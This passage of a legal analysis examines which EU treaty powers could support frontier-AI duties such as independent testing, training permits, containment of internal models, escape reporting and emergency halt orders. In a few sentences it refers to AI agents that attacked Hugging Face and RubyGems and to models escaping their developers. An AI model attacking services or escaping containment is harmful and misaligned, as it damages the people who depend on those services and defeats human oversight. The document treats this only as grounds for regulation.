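The first amendment would require independent testing of every systemic-risk model before release. It is the easiest of the three to defend because the duty concerns a product about to enter the market, and different national tests would obstruct trade in it.

A developer might reply that the AI Act already makes such obstacles unlikely. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, explains that the Act stops member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless it expressly authorises them. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a forthcoming article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that this displacement of national power is probably the Act's main effect. If France cannot introduce its own test, the EU cannot point to a French test as a reason for harmonisation.

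The firearms judgment answers this objection. A successful harmonising law always makes new national obstacles less likely, so if the developer were right, the EU could never tighten a law that worked. The amendment should also state that a model that passes the test can be sold throughout the EU, because the lack of such a guarantee counted against the tobacco directive.

The developer's better argument is that the law would be disproportionate, because waiting for an evaluator's results could delay every release, including harmless updates. But the Court gives the legislature broad discretion in complex matters and intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". A law with sensible exceptions for minor updates would probably survive a challenge.

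### Permits for the largest training runs

Article 114 can support prior authorisation. It allows the EU legislature to ban a product or attach conditions to its sale. In *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005), the Court upheld a system under which producers of smoke flavourings for food must apply for approval. An EU agency evaluates each product's safety, and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. The United Kingdom had argued that such a central procedure did not harmonise national laws.

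However, a smoke flavouring is made for sale, while a training run is a production process that may produce a model nobody ever sells. The EU would need to explain how different national rules on *making* models affect trade between member states.

Its best explanation is competition. The Court has accepted since the 1991 titanium dioxide case that different rules on factory waste can distort competition by changing production costs. Suppose one member state required a permit that took three months, and a developer there had a training cluster that cost €2 billion a year:

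€2 billion × 3/12 = €500 million

If the cluster stood idle while the developer waited for the permit, training the model would cost €500 million more than in a neighbouring state with no such rule, and the developer might well move. The Court gave a similar example in the tobacco case. When some states banned tobacco sponsorship, sports events moved to others, which could be an appreciable distortion of competition.

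The legislature has also regulated research before a product exists. The 2001 directive on clinical trials and the 2010 directive on animal experiments both relied solely on the internal market power, now Article 114. The first required authorisation before a trial could start. The second covers even basic research and requires approval for each project. Its preamble justifies the use of the internal market power partly by trade in products whose development involves animal testing. Both directives are precedents for requiring research permits under Article 114, although the Court does not treat the legislature's past practice as proof that a legal basis is correct.

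One argument against basing training permits on Article 114 is that most frontier developers are American and can train their models outside the EU. Different permit rules in Ireland and Spain would not change the cost of a training run in Texas, and Article 114 addresses differences between member states, not between Europe and the United States. No member state appears to require a training permit, so the Commission would also need evidence that some were likely to introduce one. *Vodafone* would support its case only if national governments were under real pressure to act.

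The drafters could solve part of this problem by making the permit a condition of sale. A developer could not sell in the EU a model trained with more than a set amount of computation unless it had obtained authorisation before training. This rule would apply equally to training runs in Texas and Spain, and would tie the permit to a product. But it would do little about a developer that trained a dangerous model with no plan to sell it in Europe. It would also permanently exclude the model of a developer that later decided to sell there, so the law would need to let developers apply for authorisation after training.

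Training permits would be harder to justify as proportionate than testing. The Court expects the institutions to set out the basic facts behind their choice and to show that they considered the relevant circumstances. In the firearms case, the Commission had made no formal impact assessment, but it had two evaluations of the old directive, nine other studies and a public consultation. To justify training permits, the Commission would need similar evidence that an authority can learn something useful about a model's dangers before the model exists. If an authority cannot, a developer would argue that testing after training, but before use, protects the public just as well with a much smaller burden.

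The Court would probably accept a well-supported permit system for models intended for the EU market, but it would be much less likely to accept a general power to license computation.

### Models used only inside a company

The third amendment would extend the Article 55 duties to developers that use a systemic-risk model internally. It would also have to narrow the exclusions for research and testing in Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

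The link to trade is weakest for rules on unreleased models, because the model itself does not cross a border. A government opposing the amendment would compare the model to the ashtrays in the tobacco case. Those ashtrays stayed in the café, and regulating the advertisements on them did not help anyone sell ashtrays abroad. Likewise, a rule about how a laboratory guards an unreleased model does not by itself help anyone sell models.

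The EU's most natural reply would be that internal models affect products on the market. If a developer's most capable model writes much of the code for the software it sells, a state's strict rules on internal use would raise the cost of making that software. The titanium dioxide argument would then apply again, at least to developers working in the EU.

Another reply is that the AI Act already covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU. An amendment extending that coverage to the underlying model could count as adapting the Act to new knowledge. The firearms precedent also supports this reply, because the directive regulates the possession of guns as well as their sale. But the Court linked the possession rules to a market, reasoning that states were more willing to let guns cross borders if they trusted each other's controls. States would not need that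 kind of trust for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

The EU could also argue that internal models can damage the market directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and RubyGems disrupted services that companies in many countries depend on. Such disruption is a good reason to regulate, but it does not satisfy Article 114 by itself, because a cross-border harm is different from an obstacle created by national laws. The argument would be stronger if governments responded to the next escape with conflicting orders on how to isolate models. The existing exclusions may make conflicting orders more likely, because if the AI Act does not cover a model, it probably does not stop states from regulating it either.

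The safest approach may be to rely on a passage in the tobacco judgment about circumvention. The Court accepted that a law under Article 114 can include provisions that do not themselves remove obstacles, if they are necessary to stop companies evading the ones that do. The EU could therefore argue that developers might avoid the rules for released models by keeping a powerful model internal and selling only products derived from it. This would justify duties for some internal models, but not for all:

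| Internal model | How strong is the link to the market? |
|---|---|
| The developer plans to release it in the EU | Strong, because the duties would otherwise start too late |
| The developer uses it to train or build products for the EU market | Fairly strong, especially as a rule against circumvention |
| The developer uses it in the EU but sells nothing based on it | Weak, and mainly about competition between users |
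| The developer uses it outside the EU and sells nothing based on it in Europe | Almost none |

A careful drafter would put the last two categories in a separate article or leave them out. The Court annulled the whole tobacco directive because it could not separate the lawful parts from the rest. If the rules on purely internal models were in a separate article, the Court could annul them without affecting the rules on testing.

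### A regulated market or a general power?

The disagreement over internal models reflects a wider dispute about the purpose of Article 114. Marusić (2025), in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, distinguishes a common market from a "common regulated market". Common rules remove barriers to trade in either kind of market, but in a common regulated market they also limit what companies may do, to protect the public. She argues that the AI Act does both, and that in digital matters the EU creates a market by regulating it.

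This account fits frontier AI quite well, because safety rules can help companies sell their models if customers and governments would otherwise distrust them. The account also explains why the EU can prescribe tests and security measures rather than just removing conflicting national laws.

Marusić questions how far Article 114 can support a new law. In her view, it is a strong basis if the law's objective, content and effects serve the market, but a weak one if they do so only marginally. She worries that the AI Act puts fundamental rights at its centre, and sees the addition of Article 16, on data protection, as a sign that Article 114 alone cannot support a market regulated in this way.

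That inference seems too strong. The AI Act's preamble adds Article 16 as a legal basis for specific rules on personal data, mainly in police use of AI, not to fill a general weakness in Article 114. The 2026 amendment relied on Article 114 alone. Frontier safety duties should also be easier to defend than the provisions that worry her most, because Article 114(3) names safety. Her analysis is more of a problem for internal models, where there may be no market for the EU to regulate.

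Other scholars object to the EU's growing reliance on Article 114. Marusić cites Stephen Weatherill's term "competence creep" for the gradual expansion of EU power beyond what the member states agreed to. Engel (2025), in *Licence to Regulate*, argues that Article 114 has become the default option for digital laws. *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) cites the European Media Freedom Act, which the EU based on Article 114 although the law mainly concerns democracy. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, raise doubts about the Digital Markets Act, also based on Article 114, because of how the Commission enforces it.

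Their concern is that the member states' decision to give the EU only certain powers would mean very little if it could create a "regulated market" wherever it wanted to control something. Almost every activity affects the market somehow, and differences between 27 legal systems are easy to find. A majority of governments cannot give the EU a power that the Treaties withhold, even for an excellent purpose, so it is not enough to reply that elected governments and the European Parliament have to approve every such law.

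The objection has little force against an independent testing requirement, which regulates a product that companies sell across Europe. It is much stronger against a rule for a model that no one sells, since the EU would be using its internal market power mainly because it has no express power over AI safety.

### Could an EU agency license or halt a model?

A new law could give these decisions to the AI Office or to a separate agency. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a law can authorise the Commission to decide individual cases. An agency might be more independent and find it easier to hire specialists, but the Court limits the powers the EU can give it.

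The main limit comes from *Meroni* (1958). The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. The Court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which judges could review, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. In *Romano* (1981), the Court held that an administrative body could not adopt acts with the force of law.

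Article 114 can at least support an advisory agency. In 2004 the EU created ENISA, a centre of expertise on network security. Out-Law reports that the United Kingdom thought this required a unanimous vote. The Court disagreed in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2006). It reasoned that the legislature has discretion over how to harmonise national laws, and that an expert body can help to apply the common rules in a technical field.

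The harder case concerned an agency's power to ban a practice. After the financial crisis, the EU let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power. *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation* (2013), a court press release, shows that the Court's legal adviser agreed that the power went beyond harmonisation.

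The Court upheld ESMA's power anyway, for reasons set out in *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014). ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it. It had to weigh the side effects, consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. It could also address decisions to particular companies. As European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) explains, the Court held that harmonising general laws may not be enough to keep a market united, so Article 114 can also cover individual measures about specific products.

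Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, reads the judgment as clear support for broad EU powers. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) concludes that it made *Meroni* more flexible and replaced *Romano*. But the conditions on ESMA were detailed, and an AI agency would need similar ones:

| Task | Could an agency do it alone? |
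|---|---|
| Testing models and publishing the results | Yes |
| Approving outside evaluators against published criteria | Yes |
| Granting a permit when a developer meets measurable conditions | Probably |
| Ordering a temporary halt in a defined emergency | Probably, with conditions like ESMA's |
| Deciding how much catastrophic risk society should accept | No |
| Banning a model permanently after weighing its risks and benefits | Doubtful; safer for the Commission |

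A training permit would give the agency more discretion than the law allows if the agency had to decide whether a run was "acceptably safe" without further guidance. The legislature could avoid this by specifying security levels, required tests and grounds for refusal. But the science of frontier AI may not yet be able to support such precise criteria.

Alternatively, the agency could do the technical work and leave the final decision to the Commission. The EU approves many medicines this way. It uses a faster version for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board draws up a rescue plan, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary parts. In 2024 the Court confirmed that the plan becomes binding only with the Commission's endorsement (C-551/22 P). An AI agency could draft a halt order on the same timetable, which should be quick enough for most emergencies.

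None of this would extend Article 114. If the EU has no power to regulate a purely internal model, it cannot give an agency the power to halt that model.

### What national security removes

Under Article 4(2) of the TEU, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An amendment under Article 114 of the TFEU could not require the French army to submit its own models for testing, or let an EU agency shut down a model that an intelligence service had built for itself.

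A law does not fall outside EU power just because it also protects security. The Czech Republic cited Article 4(2) in the firearms case, but the Court upheld the directive, which regulated weapons for civilian use. The same should be true of rules for a commercial model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a company cannot avoid the AI Act by arguing that its model poses a security risk.

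Two cases about data show roughly where the limit lies. In 2004 the EU agreed to give American border authorities information about airline passengers, using the internal market power as the legal basis. The Advocate General considered that basis defective, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Twenty-First Report*, and in 2006 the Court annulled the decision approving the agreement. The data came from airlines, but the transfer served public security and law enforcement. In 2009, however, the Court accepted the same legal basis for a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store customer data (C-301/06). The directive governed what companies had to do and left police access to the data to other laws.

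By this reasoning, Article 114 can support a duty on developers to secure a model or report an escape. It would be a poor basis for a system whose real purpose was to give models or test results to intelligence services. Member states can also refuse to disclose information if they consider that doing so would harm their essential security interests, which could keep inspectors away from a classified project.

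The difficult cases will involve developers that work for both commercial customers and governments. The AI Act's preamble brings a military system within the Act if someone also uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. But a developer could train a separate model under a defence contract and never use it for anything else. Even if that model's capabilities matched those of a regulated commercial model, only the member state concerned could decide what safeguards it needed.

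## What could other EU treaty powers add?

Article 114 is weakest for a model that nobody sells, so the most interesting alternatives are powers that do not depend on a sale. The EU has used such powers before. Its law on industrial accidents applies to a chemical plant that consumes everything it stores, and its nuclear law follows uranium from site to site regardless of who buys it. The main candidates have different voting rules:

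| Power | What it covers | Vote in the Council | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 192 TFEU | Environment, including human health | Qualified majority, with a few exceptions | Equal say |
| Article 207 TFEU | Trade with non-EU countries | Qualified majority | Equal say |
| Article 122(1) TFEU | Measures suited to the economic situation | Qualified majority | None |
| Article 352 TFEU | Treaty aims for which no other power exists | Unanimity | Consent |
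| Article 187 TFEU | Joint bodies for EU research | Qualified majority | Consultation |
| Article 48 TEU | The Treaties themselves | All governments agree and all states ratify | Consultation |

A qualified majority means at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

### Environmental law and the laboratory

Article 192 lets the EU pursue the aims of its environmental policy, and Article 191 includes "protecting human health" among them. The policy must follow the precautionary principle, so the legislature may act before scientists have settled how serious a danger is.

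The Seveso III Directive of 2012 rests on this power. It is named after the Italian town worst affected when a nearby chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The directive applies to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, whatever the operator does with it. For chlorine, basic duties start at 10 tonnes and stricter ones at 25. Above the higher threshold, the operator must send the authority a safety report before starting up and write an emergency plan, and the authority inspects the site about once a year. If the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the member state must prohibit the operator from using the site. National authorities report major accidents to the Commission, and should also report instructive near misses.

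Directive 2009/41 is closer still to the frontier case because it covers research. It applies to laboratories that modify micro-organisms or work with modified ones, and sorts their work into four classes of risk, each with its own containment measures. A laboratory must get written consent from the national authority before starting work of moderate or high risk. If the site is new to such work, the authority has up to 90 days to decide. If a significant and potentially dangerous quantity of modified micro-organisms escapes, the laboratory must tell the authority immediately. The authority can suspend or end the work if it learns of new risks.

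Together, the two directives contain versions of four of the five example duties: incident reporting, containment, prior authorisation and halting work when ordered. All four apply before anything is sold. A similar law for AI could be based on the amount of computation instead of tonnes, and could classify a laboratory's work by what its model can do. A company training a model that might help design a pathogen would need prior authorisation, isolated servers and an emergency plan.

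The design is attractive, but the legal argument for it is much weaker, because the law's real aim and content would have to be environmental. Chlorine and microbes injure people by reaching them through air, water or soil, whereas any harm from a file of model weights depends on what a person or another computer does next. The agents that attacked RubyGems caused no pollution. If the Commission relied on the risk that an agent might one day open the valves at a chemical works, the same reasoning would extend the environment power to the security of almost every computer in Europe. The reference to human health doesn't solve the problem either, because it describes an aim of environmental policy, and the Treaty's separate article on public health, Article 168, rules out harmonisation for most purposes.

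The argument is strongest for biology. A rule for models that could help someone build a pathogen would at least be aimed at preventing the kind of release that Directive 2009/41 covers. Drafters could put the rule in its own chapter and cite Article 192 alongside Article 114, much as the 2023 batteries regulation relies on Article 192 for its waste rules. Even then, a court might well decide that the pathogen is the environmental hazard and the model is only a tool for making it.

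Both directives also regulate only sites inside the EU, so a similar law for AI would not reach a training cluster in Texas. A data centre in Ireland can already come under Seveso III if it stores 2,500 tonnes of diesel for its backup generators, but its duties then concern the diesel.

### Export controls on model weights

Article 207 empowers the EU to run a common trade policy, including "export policy". The power is exclusive, so member states may legislate only if the EU lets them. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 uses this power to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. A company needs a licence, normally from its national authority, to export an item on the EU's list. Emailing a controlled file to someone outside the EU counts as an export, and so does letting them download it.

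Such controls fall within trade policy even though they exist mainly for security. The Court of Justice held this in two German cases in 1995, *Werner* (C-70/94) and *Leifer* (C-83/94). *Werner* concerned an industrial furnace bound for Libya.

Several things determine whether the regulation covers model weights:

- **The definitions.** Software means programs, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use goods. A long list of learned numbers fits neither definition neatly, although an authority could argue that the weights are part of the program that runs them.
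- **The list.** An update in September 2025 added items such as quantum computers and advanced chips, but no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.
- **The catch-all clause.** An authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.
- **Publication.** The list does not control software or technology already in the public domain, so an entry for weights would probably not cover a model that anyone can download.

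The Commission can extend the list by delegated act, but only to reflect international commitments. The EU would have to amend the regulation to list model weights on its own initiative. An entry might resemble the controls the United States announced in January 2025, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The United States abandoned that rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

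A rule requiring a licence to export model weights could support part of the duty on containment and security. Thieves would ignore it, but developers applying for a licence would have to know where their copies are, and the authority could require encryption and a secure server at the destination. The rule would apply only when weights left the EU, so a developer that trained a model in Paris and used it only there would not need a licence, and neither would an American developer whose weights never entered Europe.

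The trade power also covers imports, and the EU has used it to regulate how companies abroad make their products. From December 2027, a 2024 regulation based on Articles 114 and 207 will keep goods made with forced labour off the EU market, whichever country they come from. The EU could similarly refuse entry to a model trained without the required safeguards. But Article 207 would add little to the internal market power, because the rule would have to apply equally to models trained in the EU.

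A ban aimed at particular foreign developers would be riskier. In January 2026 the EU adopted a regulation under its trade and energy powers to phase out Russian gas, and Hungary challenged it in court. IENE's *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice* (2026) reports that Hungary's foreign minister argued that such a ban is a sanction, which needs unanimity. MLex's *Hungary challenges EU law phasing out Russian gas imports* (2026) reports that Hungary also formally claims that the regulation has the wrong legal basis and disproportionately affects a country that still depends on Russian energy. A government friendly to the United States could similarly argue that a law singling out American models is a sanction and needs unanimity.

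### Emergency measures

Article 122(1) allows the Council to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity between member states, particularly if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products. The Council votes on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament has no vote and no right to be consulted beforehand (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*).

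This makes the procedure very quick. During the 2022 energy crisis, the Council adopted an emergency regulation on 6 October, about three weeks after the Commission proposed it. The regulation entered into force two days later and lasted until the end of 2024, according to *The uncertainty regarding the price cap levy of Regulation 2022/1854* (Vovk, 2026). Among other things, it made oil, gas, coal and refining companies pay a "solidarity contribution" from their surplus profits. Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis* reports that the Commission estimated this could raise €28.7 billion for 2022 and 2023. So the Council has already used Article 122 to impose expensive duties on private companies.

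If agents built on one developer's models disabled card payments in a dozen member states, the Council could use Article 122 to order the developer to suspend those models for three months, disconnect its European training clusters from the internet and give investigators access. Of the five example duties, the duty to obey an order to halt fits Article 122 best.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Council can use Article 122 only in an emergency. Mańko contrasts the Council legal service's view that the whole article requires one with a study for Parliament, which notes that the first paragraph mentions no crisis. The measure must also be economic. The Council's legal service interprets this fairly strictly, while the head of the Commission's legal service, writing in a private capacity, would accept a non-economic measure with significant economic consequences. An order to halt after a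 collapse of card payments should satisfy the looser test and perhaps the stricter one. A permit scheme meant to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet affected the economy would probably fail both.

The Council's legal service also insists that the measures be temporary, but the Council has found a way to prepare in advance. A 2022 regulation on medical supplies is permanent, although the Council can activate its powers only in a public health emergency and for a limited time. An equivalent for AI could name the authority, the companies' duties and the conditions for a halt beforehand, which would be more useful than drafting an order during a crisis. The Council would still need to explain what economic emergency the framework was for.

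#### The cases in court

Three sets of cases could narrow the use of Article 122, or confirm how wide it is.

The case most relevant to preparedness is Parliament's challenge to SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in defence loans that the Council created in May 2025. Parliament argues that the scheme really pursues industrial policy and needed Article 173, not Article 122, as its legal basis, according to the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). It also claims that the Council failed to explain its choice properly. Parliament has asked for the regulation to stay in effect until the Court decides, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The Commission calls Article 122 the "sole and appropriate" basis, Eunews reports.

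Famà points out in *More Debt or Less Security?* that SAFE aims to make Europe ready to defend itself by 2030, whereas the loans made during the financial crisis and the pandemic responded to ongoing economic crises. If the Court accepts readiness as a reason, a dormant framework for AI emergencies becomes much easier to justify. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the scheme.

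For duties on companies, the energy cases matter more. Belgium's Constitutional Court has asked whether the Council could validly base the rules on the solidarity contribution on Article 122(1), according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). PwC's *Stay of execution of EU energy crisis contribution* reports that in one German case, a lower tax court suspended enforcement of the contribution, and the country's highest tax court dismissed the tax office's appeal because it had "serious doubts" about the contribution's legality. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearings* (2026) lists a hearing on the Belgian case, along with Irish and Italian ones, for 9 June 2026, and the judgment would matter to a developer facing a halt order.

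Hungary has brought the remaining case, against a December 2025 regulation that stops roughly €200 billion of Russian central bank assets from returning to Russia. According to *Необъяснимые заморозки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Hungary argues that there was no sudden crisis, that the measure has no direct link to the EU's economic situation and no time limit, and that it is really a sanction. Hungary has since changed government and may withdraw the case. The same objections would apply to an AI measure that the Council adopted as a precaution and kept in force indefinitely.

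None of these cases appears to have ended in a judgment yet. Whatever the Court decides, there is a democratic objection to using Article 122 for lasting measures. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a trend, beginning in the pandemic, towards emergency powers that leave Parliament out. Under its own rules, Parliament now invites the Commission to explain its choice of Article 122, but if Parliament dislikes the explanation, it can only sue. That may be tolerable for a three-month halt, but a permanent system of training permits ought to go through Parliament.

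### The flexibility clause

Article 352 lets the EU act when action is needed to achieve one of the Treaties' objectives and "the Treaties have not provided the necessary powers". It seems well suited to a new technology. The EU's predecessor used the clause, together with its power to legislate for the common market, to adopt the original Seveso directive in 1982, because the Treaty had no environment article until 1987. In 2007 the EU used the clause to create its Agency for Fundamental Rights.

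Every EU government must agree to a measure under Article 352, and the European Parliament must consent. The Commission must also alert national parliaments to the proposal. Since the German Constitutional Court's 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the German government may vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a law approving the measure. One reluctant government or a German coalition dispute could therefore block an AI law for years, or force the other governments to weaken it.

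The clause also has legal limits. In Opinion 2/94 (1996), the Court of Justice held that the European Community could not use it to join the European Convention on Human Rights. The clause cannot widen the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the Treaties, or in effect amend them without the proper procedure. Joining the Convention would have placed the Community inside a separate international system, which the Court thought was a change of constitutional significance.

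A duty on a few companies to contain their internal models is a much smaller step than that. It would extend existing safety rules to a closely related danger. Even a permit system for training would probably not count as a disguised Treaty amendment. But an EU authority with final control over all large computing clusters in Europe, including ones that governments use, would look much more like a transfer of power that the member states have to ratify.

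The law would also need a suitable objective. In a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, the member states ruled out using Article 352 solely to promote peace, the EU's values and the well-being of its peoples. The law would have to serve a more specific objective, such as the internal market, environmental protection or scientific and technological progress. Safe AI development arguably serves scientific and technological progress. If so, Article 352 could support all five duties for internal models in Europe, including those for which Article 114 is weakest. Getting all 27 governments to agree would be much harder than making the legal case.

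### A "CERN for AI"

The EU can also attach conditions to the use of its funding and supercomputers. Article 187 allows it to set up joint undertakings, which carry out EU research programmes with partners such as member states and companies. One of them, EuroHPC, buys and runs supercomputers. Since a 2024 amendment, it has also supported "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers computing power and help with training models.

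*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes much further by proposing a public laboratory named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The laboratory would research trustworthy general-purpose AI and develop its own models, with trusted countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

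The proposal includes several conditions that resemble safety duties. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would see only less sensitive research. A member that transferred technology without permission could lose its votes, access or, eventually, membership. The laboratory could also rent out spare computing capacity under contracts that require tenants to run their models in isolation, admit independent testers, report escapes and stop when told to. Because the laboratory would own the computers, it could also switch them off without first having to establish when a model reaches the market.

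But accepting these terms would be voluntary. Developers with their own data centres could decline, and the largest developers need European money least. According to the think tank, Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. A joint undertaking would therefore mostly bind smaller European companies and universities, which are not currently the main source of frontier risk.

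The laboratory could also add to the risk. The Centre for Future Generations wants it to eventually be able to advance the most capable AI systems in the world, which would make it a frontier developer with the same containment problem as OpenAI. The proposal includes a board of independent experts to keep the work in line with the laboratory's mission, under the control of the member countries. Public control should reduce the commercial pressure to release a model early, but it doesn't stop a model from escaping.

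The main attraction of Article 187 is speed. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas founding an intergovernmental organisation like the original CERN usually takes years. But hiring may take longer than the legal work. EuroHPC had only 36 staff when it was audited for 2023, and AI researchers are harder to recruit than most specialists.

### Changing the Treaties

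The member states could end the argument about legal bases by giving the EU an express power over AI safety. A new treaty article might allow Parliament and the Council to regulate "the development and use of AI systems that could endanger the public, whether or not anyone places them on the market". This would support all five duties at every stage of a model's life, at least inside the EU.

Article 48 TEU has a simplified procedure for changing the TFEU's rules on internal policies, but it cannot increase the EU's powers. A new AI power would need the ordinary procedure:

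1. A government, Parliament or the Commission proposes the change.
2. The European Council, made up mainly of heads of state or government, decides by simple majority whether to examine it.
3. A convention that includes members of national parliaments and the European Parliament makes recommendations. The European Council can skip this step for a small change if Parliament consents.
4. The governments agree on a text unanimously.
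5. Every member state ratifies it under its own constitution, which may mean a referendum.

The last big revision of the EU Treaties shows how difficult treaty change can be. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005. Governments reworked much of it into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. Irish voters rejected that treaty in 2008 but approved it in a second vote, and it entered into force in December 2009. A single article on AI would be simpler, but once governments open the Treaties, some will want to discuss other changes too.

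### Euratom as a model

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 is a precedent for a European treaty on a single dangerous technology. It created the European Atomic Energy Community, which still exists alongside the EU and shares its members and institutions. The founders wanted to develop a nuclear industry and make it safe, much as the EU wants to do with AI.

The treaty centres on a safeguards system, which checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. An operator tells the Commission about the basic design of its plant and keeps records of the material it holds. Inspectors compare the records with what they find. They have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. If an operator refuses access, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue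 the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

The sanctions range from a warning to removal of the material. In between, the Commission and the member state can appoint someone to run the company for up to four months. The Commission used this sanction in 1990 against a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, that had mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The Court upheld the decision in 1993.

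Under the treaty, the Community owns all "special fissile materials" subject to safeguards, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, even when a private company made or bought them. The company keeps an unlimited right to use what it lawfully holds, so the Community's ownership is largely formal. A supply agency also has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear materials, although companies usually negotiate the terms themselves.

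| Euratom rule | Nearest rule for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Operators account for all their nuclear material | The Code's register of devices that hold a copy of the model, which is voluntary |
| Inspectors have access to sites, data and people at all times | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and inspect premises for some AI systems |
| Companies notify new plants at least three months before signing the first contracts | Developers notify a model within two weeks of its meeting the systemic-risk condition |
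| The Commission must assent to safety measures for particularly dangerous experiments that could affect another member state | None |
| An administrator can run a company temporarily | None |
| The Community owns the most dangerous materials | None |
| A public agency has the exclusive right to supply them | None |

Article 34, the rule on dangerous experiments, is the most relevant to training permits because it applies before the experiment and addresses the danger to neighbouring countries. However, it places the duty on the member state, not the company.

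#### Nuclear safety and Case C-29/99

Even a treaty written for one technology can leave gaps. The Euratom Treaty lets the Community set standards to protect people from radiation but has no chapter on reactor safety. So when the Council approved Euratom's membership of an international convention on nuclear safety, it attached a declaration that took a narrow view of the Community's powers. The Commission asked the Court to annul part of the declaration.

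In Case C-29/99 (2002), the Court mostly agreed with the Commission. It refused to separate the protection of the public from the safety of the radiation source. Euratom could not itself authorise the building or operation of a nuclear plant. But to protect health, it could pass a law requiring every member state to have an authorisation system. A 2009 directive now requires such systems, with national regulators that can suspend a plant's operation.

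The judgment shows that a short Treaty clause on protecting people from dangerous AI systems might be enough to support training permits and halt orders, even if it mentioned neither. It gives little support for basing such measures on the EU's current powers, because the Court was interpreting a treaty devoted entirely to nuclear energy. A developer would argue that a power to regulate the market cannot be read as broadly.

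#### What would carry over

Nuclear safeguards work partly because plutonium is hard to make and impossible to copy. If ten kilograms are missing from a store, inspectors know something is wrong. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so accounting for weights would prove much less. Public ownership of weights would be fairly pointless for the same reason.

Advanced chips are a better equivalent of uranium because a few companies make them, training a frontier model takes many thousands, and they cannot be copied like software. An AI treaty could require owners of large clusters to declare their chips, announce new data centres before building them and let inspectors check how the chips are used. Regulators issuing permits would then have something physical to measure. Inspectors would still need access to the software to find out whether a cluster was training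 a new model or serving customers, which is more intrusive than weighing uranium.

The Euratom treaty also doesn't apply to defence uses, as the Court confirmed in 2005 in a case about a small British naval training reactor (C-61/03). Member states would almost certainly insist on the same exclusion for AI.

The six founders signed the Euratom Treaty less than two years after their first ministerial meeting in 1955, at a time when Europe had hardly any commercial nuclear industry to object. An AI treaty, by contrast, would need the agreement of 27 states, some of which are competing for the data centres it would regulate.

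## What would an international treaty add?

The EU's own legal options do little about a developer that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe. A treaty with countries outside the EU could cover that developer if the United States joined. It could also cover military models, which EU law leaves to the member states. But treaties create duties for governments, and the EU would normally still have to pass a law before companies had any duties.

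### How the EU concludes a treaty

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out the procedure. The EU recently followed it to join the Framework Convention on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. (Despite its name, it is not part of the EU.) The convention went through five steps:

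1. The Commission asks the Council for permission to negotiate. It did so in August 2022, in the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022).
2. The Council authorises the talks and can give the negotiator instructions.
3. When the negotiators have agreed a text, the Council authorises the EU's signature. The EU signed on 5 September 2024.
4. Parliament decides whether to consent, if the treaty covers a field in which it legislates jointly with the Council. It consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
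5. The Council concludes the treaty and the EU ratifies it. The Council acted in April, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

This took almost three years and nine months, for a treaty that required no new EU legislation.

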